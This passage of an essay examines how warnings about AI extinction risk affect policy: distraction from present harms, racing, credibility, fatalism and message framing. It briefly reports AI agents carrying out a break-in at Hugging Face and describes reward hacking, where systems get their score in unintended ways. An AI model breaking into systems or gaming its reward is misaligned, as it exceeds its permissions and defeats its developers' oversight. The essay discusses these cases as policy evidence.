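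This is good evidence about what individuals think just after reading a few headlines. It doesn't settle what happens in a legislature, because participants rated each danger separately and could rate them all highly, while a committee has limited time and must take time from deepfakes if it wants to spend more on superintelligence. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false.

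Evidence about laws and funding also counts against a large distraction effect. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes around the time he vetoed SB 1047, and that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check these examples. Funders also kept supporting the older causes. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021.

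The critics' case is stronger for the institutions that came out of the Bletchley summit. Britain's AI Security Institute stopped working on bias in 2025, though the government's new emphasis on national security contributed at least as much to that change as fear of extinction did. The International AI Safety Report left bias out of its 2026 edition.

In most legislatures, the promised benefits of AI draw more attention away from present harms than the risk of extinction does. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most witnesses represented the technology industry, and by Leach's account their talk of benefits displaced discussion of current harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) found a similar imbalance in American state committees, which discussed AI's benefits for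 government services in 83% of cases and its risks in 58%. Existential risk also ranked low in the news coverage that *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined, coming fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risk.

The quarrel over whether warnings about misaligned AI distract from AI's present harms may do more damage than the distraction. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that people on both sides distrust AI companies and support many of the same policies. It warns that sorting everyone into two hostile camps will make cooperation harder, as happened with climate change and Covid-19. A company that opposes mandatory audits benefits when supporters of audits attack one another.

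### Hype and racing

Campaigners who warn that AI could overpower humanity have to say that AI will be extremely powerful. Investors may take this as a reason to buy, and governments may take it as a reason to build such AI before their rivals do. If they then hurry, the warning adds to the danger, because developers have less time to make the systems safe.

Sam Altman made the best-known claim that raising the alarm backfired. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky had been warning for about two decades that such systems would kill everyone. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI shut down, but some evidence supports the claim. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprinted New York Times profile, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the venture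 capitalist Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel became their first major investor. Altman also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Employees of leading AI companies told the profile's writer, somewhat sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction had inspired their choice of career.

Altman's writing shows how a warning about AI can become a reason to build it. Ten months before OpenAI existed, he wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence (quoted in Wright, 2023, *Sam Altman, aspiring savior*). In the same post, he hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Wright suspects that Altman counted himself among the good guys.

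So the warning probably helped create at least two of the leading AI companies, at a time when few other people took AGI seriously. It's less clear how much the warning sped up the technology. Google researchers published the transformer, the design that ChatGPT relies on, in 2017 while working on machine translation. Somebody would very likely have scaled it up without Yudkowsky, perhaps a few years later and perhaps with less interest in safety.

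Warnings explain much less of the money that arrived after ChatGPT, when investors could try the product themselves. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the increase, and offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a mixed case, because alarm about misaligned AI added urgency to a race that capability trends and fear of China had already suggested. Aschenbrenner had worked on alignment at OpenAI and took the danger of losing control seriously, but his argument started from capabilities. He extended the trends in computing power and efficiency between GPT-2 and GPT-4, concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027, and expected automated AI research to produce superintelligence soon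 afterwards. He thought it would be disastrous for China to build it first, so he wanted the United States to lock down its laboratories and expected the government to take over the project. He then started an investment fund.

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and the highest defence priority for their supplies. The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay and resembled his plan, but it contained nothing about keeping AGI under control. Rivalry with China and improving models explain the recommendation better than the misalignment warning does. Some members of Congress likewise take AGI seriously mainly because they want to beat China.

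The original Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent for campaigners. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning helped start the American programme. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and in 1945 Szilard petitioned President Truman to restrict the use of the American one.

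Whether policymakers decide to race depends largely on what they think the winner gets. Szilard feared a weapon that its builder could control, so it made sense to try to build it first. If nobody can control superintelligence, the first country to build it would just be the first to lose control of it. Campaigners who say only that AI will be immensely powerful therefore encourage a race, but explaining misalignment gives policymakers a reason not to. Representative Jill Tokuda seems to have understood this in 2025, when she asked whether a mistake by any country, including America, could endanger everyone.

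### Lost credibility

Every false alarm may make the next warning easier to ignore. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, no disaster followed, and sceptics have brought up the episode ever since. Research on other hazards suggests that false alarms do weaken later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the earlier warnings had been false, presumably because residents had stopped taking cover.

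Advocates who claim near-certainty take the greatest risk. Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 0% in 2022 and the chance of extinction at 99% a year later, according to TIME (2023). He also proposed that governments halt AI development worldwide and, if necessary, bomb data centres that broke the agreement. Extreme claims can win attention: a reporter raised his article at a White House briefing, and Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman, had him on his podcast. But they also make their author easy to dismiss. A New Statesman (2025) reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky was not "a serious person" and that treating him as one did harm.

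The label "doomer" has spread to people who make much weaker claims. J. D. Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, and by September 2025 "doomer" had become a term of abuse in Washington, according to DT Next. A year later, President Trump aimed his "hoax" remark at AI company heads whose estimates of the risk are far below Yudkowsky's. Advocates can't prevent this entirely, since opponents with money at stake will look for an insult whatever the message. But a cautious forecast is easier to defend. If no catastrophe comes by 2030, an adviser who gave it a 10% chance was probably right to expect none, a defence that isn't available to one who said 99%.

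Predicting dates carries a similar risk. If AI agents have not come close to taking over the internet by September 2027, opponents will quote Amodei's timeline of 6 to 12 months and leave out his "might". Yudkowsky now refuses to discuss timelines, which protects him from this but gives legislators no date to check.

Sceptics' forecasts can also look wrong in hindsight. In November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) said that standard techniques were reducing catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude every year. Eight months later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The incidents of 2026 probably raised advocates' credibility more than any change of tone could have.

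### Fatalism

People who hear that disaster is coming may conclude that nothing can be done. El Louadi says extinction talk causes "public paralysis", in which people accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse, but does not measure the effect. Psychologists have studied similar effects for decades in research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people.

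Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave Yale students either a frightening booklet about tetanus or a milder one. Some students also received a map showing the campus health centre and advice on planning a visit. About 28% of those given the map and advice went for the injection, compared with 3% of the others. Students needed some reason to worry, but making the booklet more frightening had little effect on how many went.

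*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the researchers found no conditions under which they backfired. The messages worked roughly twice as well when they also told people that the recommended step would help and that they could take it.

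That is reassuring for advocates, but much of this research concerns health, where people can protect themselves with something like an injection or a condom. A large experiment on climate change is closer to the case of AI, because no individual can solve that problem either. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 approaches on some 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information made people considerably more willing to share a message on social media, but they put less effort into a tedious task that paid for planting trees. An AI campaign could similarly get millions of views but persuade people to do very little work.

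Politicians can act on a warning more easily than the public can, because they can ask a parliamentary question, sign a statement or propose an amendment. Even so, some accept the warning but lose hope in the remedy, as Lady Neville-Jones did when the Lords debated a moratorium. ControlAI's method addresses this problem quite well, since each briefing ends with something the politician can do that day. Its demand for a worldwide ban is less helpful, because a frightened politician may see no way to bring one about.

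Yudkowsky himself despaired in 2022, when he announced that MIRI's new aim was to help humanity die "with dignity". He went back to campaigning the next year, after the hosts of a cryptocurrency podcast took him more seriously than he had expected.

### Poor remedies

An emergency can also lead governments to act too quickly, in secret, or with too much power in too few hands. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and Americans spent much of the next two decades arguing about the surveillance it allowed. If AI is as powerful as the warnings suggest, similar mistakes could do more harm. Outside scientists could not check the safety of a system built in a single secret project of the kind Aschenbrenner expected, and the few officials in charge would have a huge advantage over everyone else.

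This problem is already visible, on a small scale, in the breadth of the Sanders-Casar bill's ban on deceptive systems and of the inspection powers that British ministers reportedly sought in October. El Louadi adds that the largest firms can escape competition law by presenting themselves as the only ones competent to manage the danger. This is a version of the regulatory-capture charge that David Sacks made against Amodei.

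So far, however, governments have mostly erred by doing too little. Trump's accord with the AI companies is voluntary, the California and New York laws largely require disclosure, and no country has nationalised a laboratory. Legislators can also write limits into emergency powers, as Alex Sobel did in his proposed off switch for data centres. This is much easier before an emergency than during one, which is an argument for warning them early.

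Individuals might also take drastic action. When the New York Times asked Yudkowsky whether his followers might turn to violence, he replied that humanity was more likely to perish "of doing too little here than too much". He may be right, but he didn't answer the question. A campaigner who tells people that everyone will die has good reason to add, every time, that violence would be wrong and would wreck the cause.

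### Whether to name extinction

Campaigners disagree about how much of the danger to describe. ControlAI and MIRI talk openly about extinction and ask for a ban on superintelligence. Nate Soares of MIRI has urged people in AI policy to say what they believe without embarrassment, because listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of an idea. Campaigners who take this approach also fear that a politician who has heard only about "security" will be satisfied with measures against hackers.

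Others prefer to talk about testing, incidents and national security. Nathan Calvin took this approach with SB 1047, so that people with different worries could vote for the same bill. Omaar gave the Senate a stronger reason for restraint, arguing that apocalyptic religious language prevents good-faith efforts to deal with the risks.

The cautious approach has achieved more than the frank one. The EU's code of practice, SB 53 and the British institute's tests all came from people who mostly spoke about catastrophic risk, transparency or the limits of current knowledge. The frank campaigns have produced signatures, debates and bills, but no law. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the cautious side usually asked for less, and a company will accept a duty to publish its safety plan far more readily than a ban on its main ambition. The two sides also overlap, since the group that published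 the extinction statement also sponsored SB 1047 through its lobbying arm.

Advocates who cautiously speak only of "security" may get a real policy for a problem other than loss of control. When Rishi Sunak described Britain's tests in 2026, he left out loss of control, and the Trump administration's strictest action against Anthropic's models was about misuse. SB 53 and the EU code avoided this because their drafters named loss of control in the text, and people could still support them without mentioning extinction.

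Frankness also made some funders nervous about the Center for AI Policy and may have contributed to its closure. Nobody has run an experiment that sends legislators two versions of the same request, one that mentions extinction and one that doesn't, to compare how many act on each. Schiff and Schiff have shown that researchers can run this kind of experiment with thousands of legislative offices.

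The frank groups may also help the cautious ones by making them look reasonable in comparison. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. In two experiments with 2,772 people, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a radical faction increased support for the moderate faction of the same movement. After Just Stop Oil blocked a British motorway in 2022, people who had become more aware of the group also became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation.

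These findings don't transfer neatly to AI. In the experiments, the effect came from radical tactics, such as damaging property, rather than radical demands. ControlAI makes a radical demand, but its tactics are emails, meetings and polite letters. California offers better evidence, because Anthropic praised SB 53 for being less prescriptive than SB 1047, so the failure of a strict bill seems to have made a milder one easier to accept. But SB 1047 was far less radical than a ban on superintelligence. A proposal that most legislators find absurd could instead make milder ones harder to pass, particularly when opponents call everyone involved a doomer.

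### What a careful message contains

Advocates can avoid many of these problems, without hiding what they fear, by stating how uncertain they are. Experts disagree about the danger. Field cites a large survey of AI researchers in which about 40% saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, which means that most did not. Admitting this doesn't weaken the case for action as much as campaigners may think. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He points out that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights. A 5% chance of disaster is 500,000 times higher. Unlike the aviation figure, which is a count, the 5% is a guess, but it would have to be too high by an enormous factor before the danger was small enough to ignore.

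The message also needs to explain how AI could become dangerous. A legislator who hears only that "AI could kill everyone" may imagine terrorists, robots or nothing at all, and an ambitious government may decide to build such an AI first. Explaining that "developers reward a system for its score, and it learns to get the score in ways they did not want" adds one sentence and is much harder to mistake for a reason to race. The evidence should be something a sceptical aide can check in an afternoon. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence than a list of famous signatories, because the company that caused it disclosed it and METR investigated it.

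A request should be proportionate to the evidence and small enough for the listener to carry out. Someone who thinks that only a worldwide ban would be enough can say so and still ask for a first step. In California, for example, an advocate could describe the break-in, explain why the agents did it, admit that nobody knows whether more capable systems would do something far worse, and ask a legislator to require developers to report the next break-in even if nobody is hurt.
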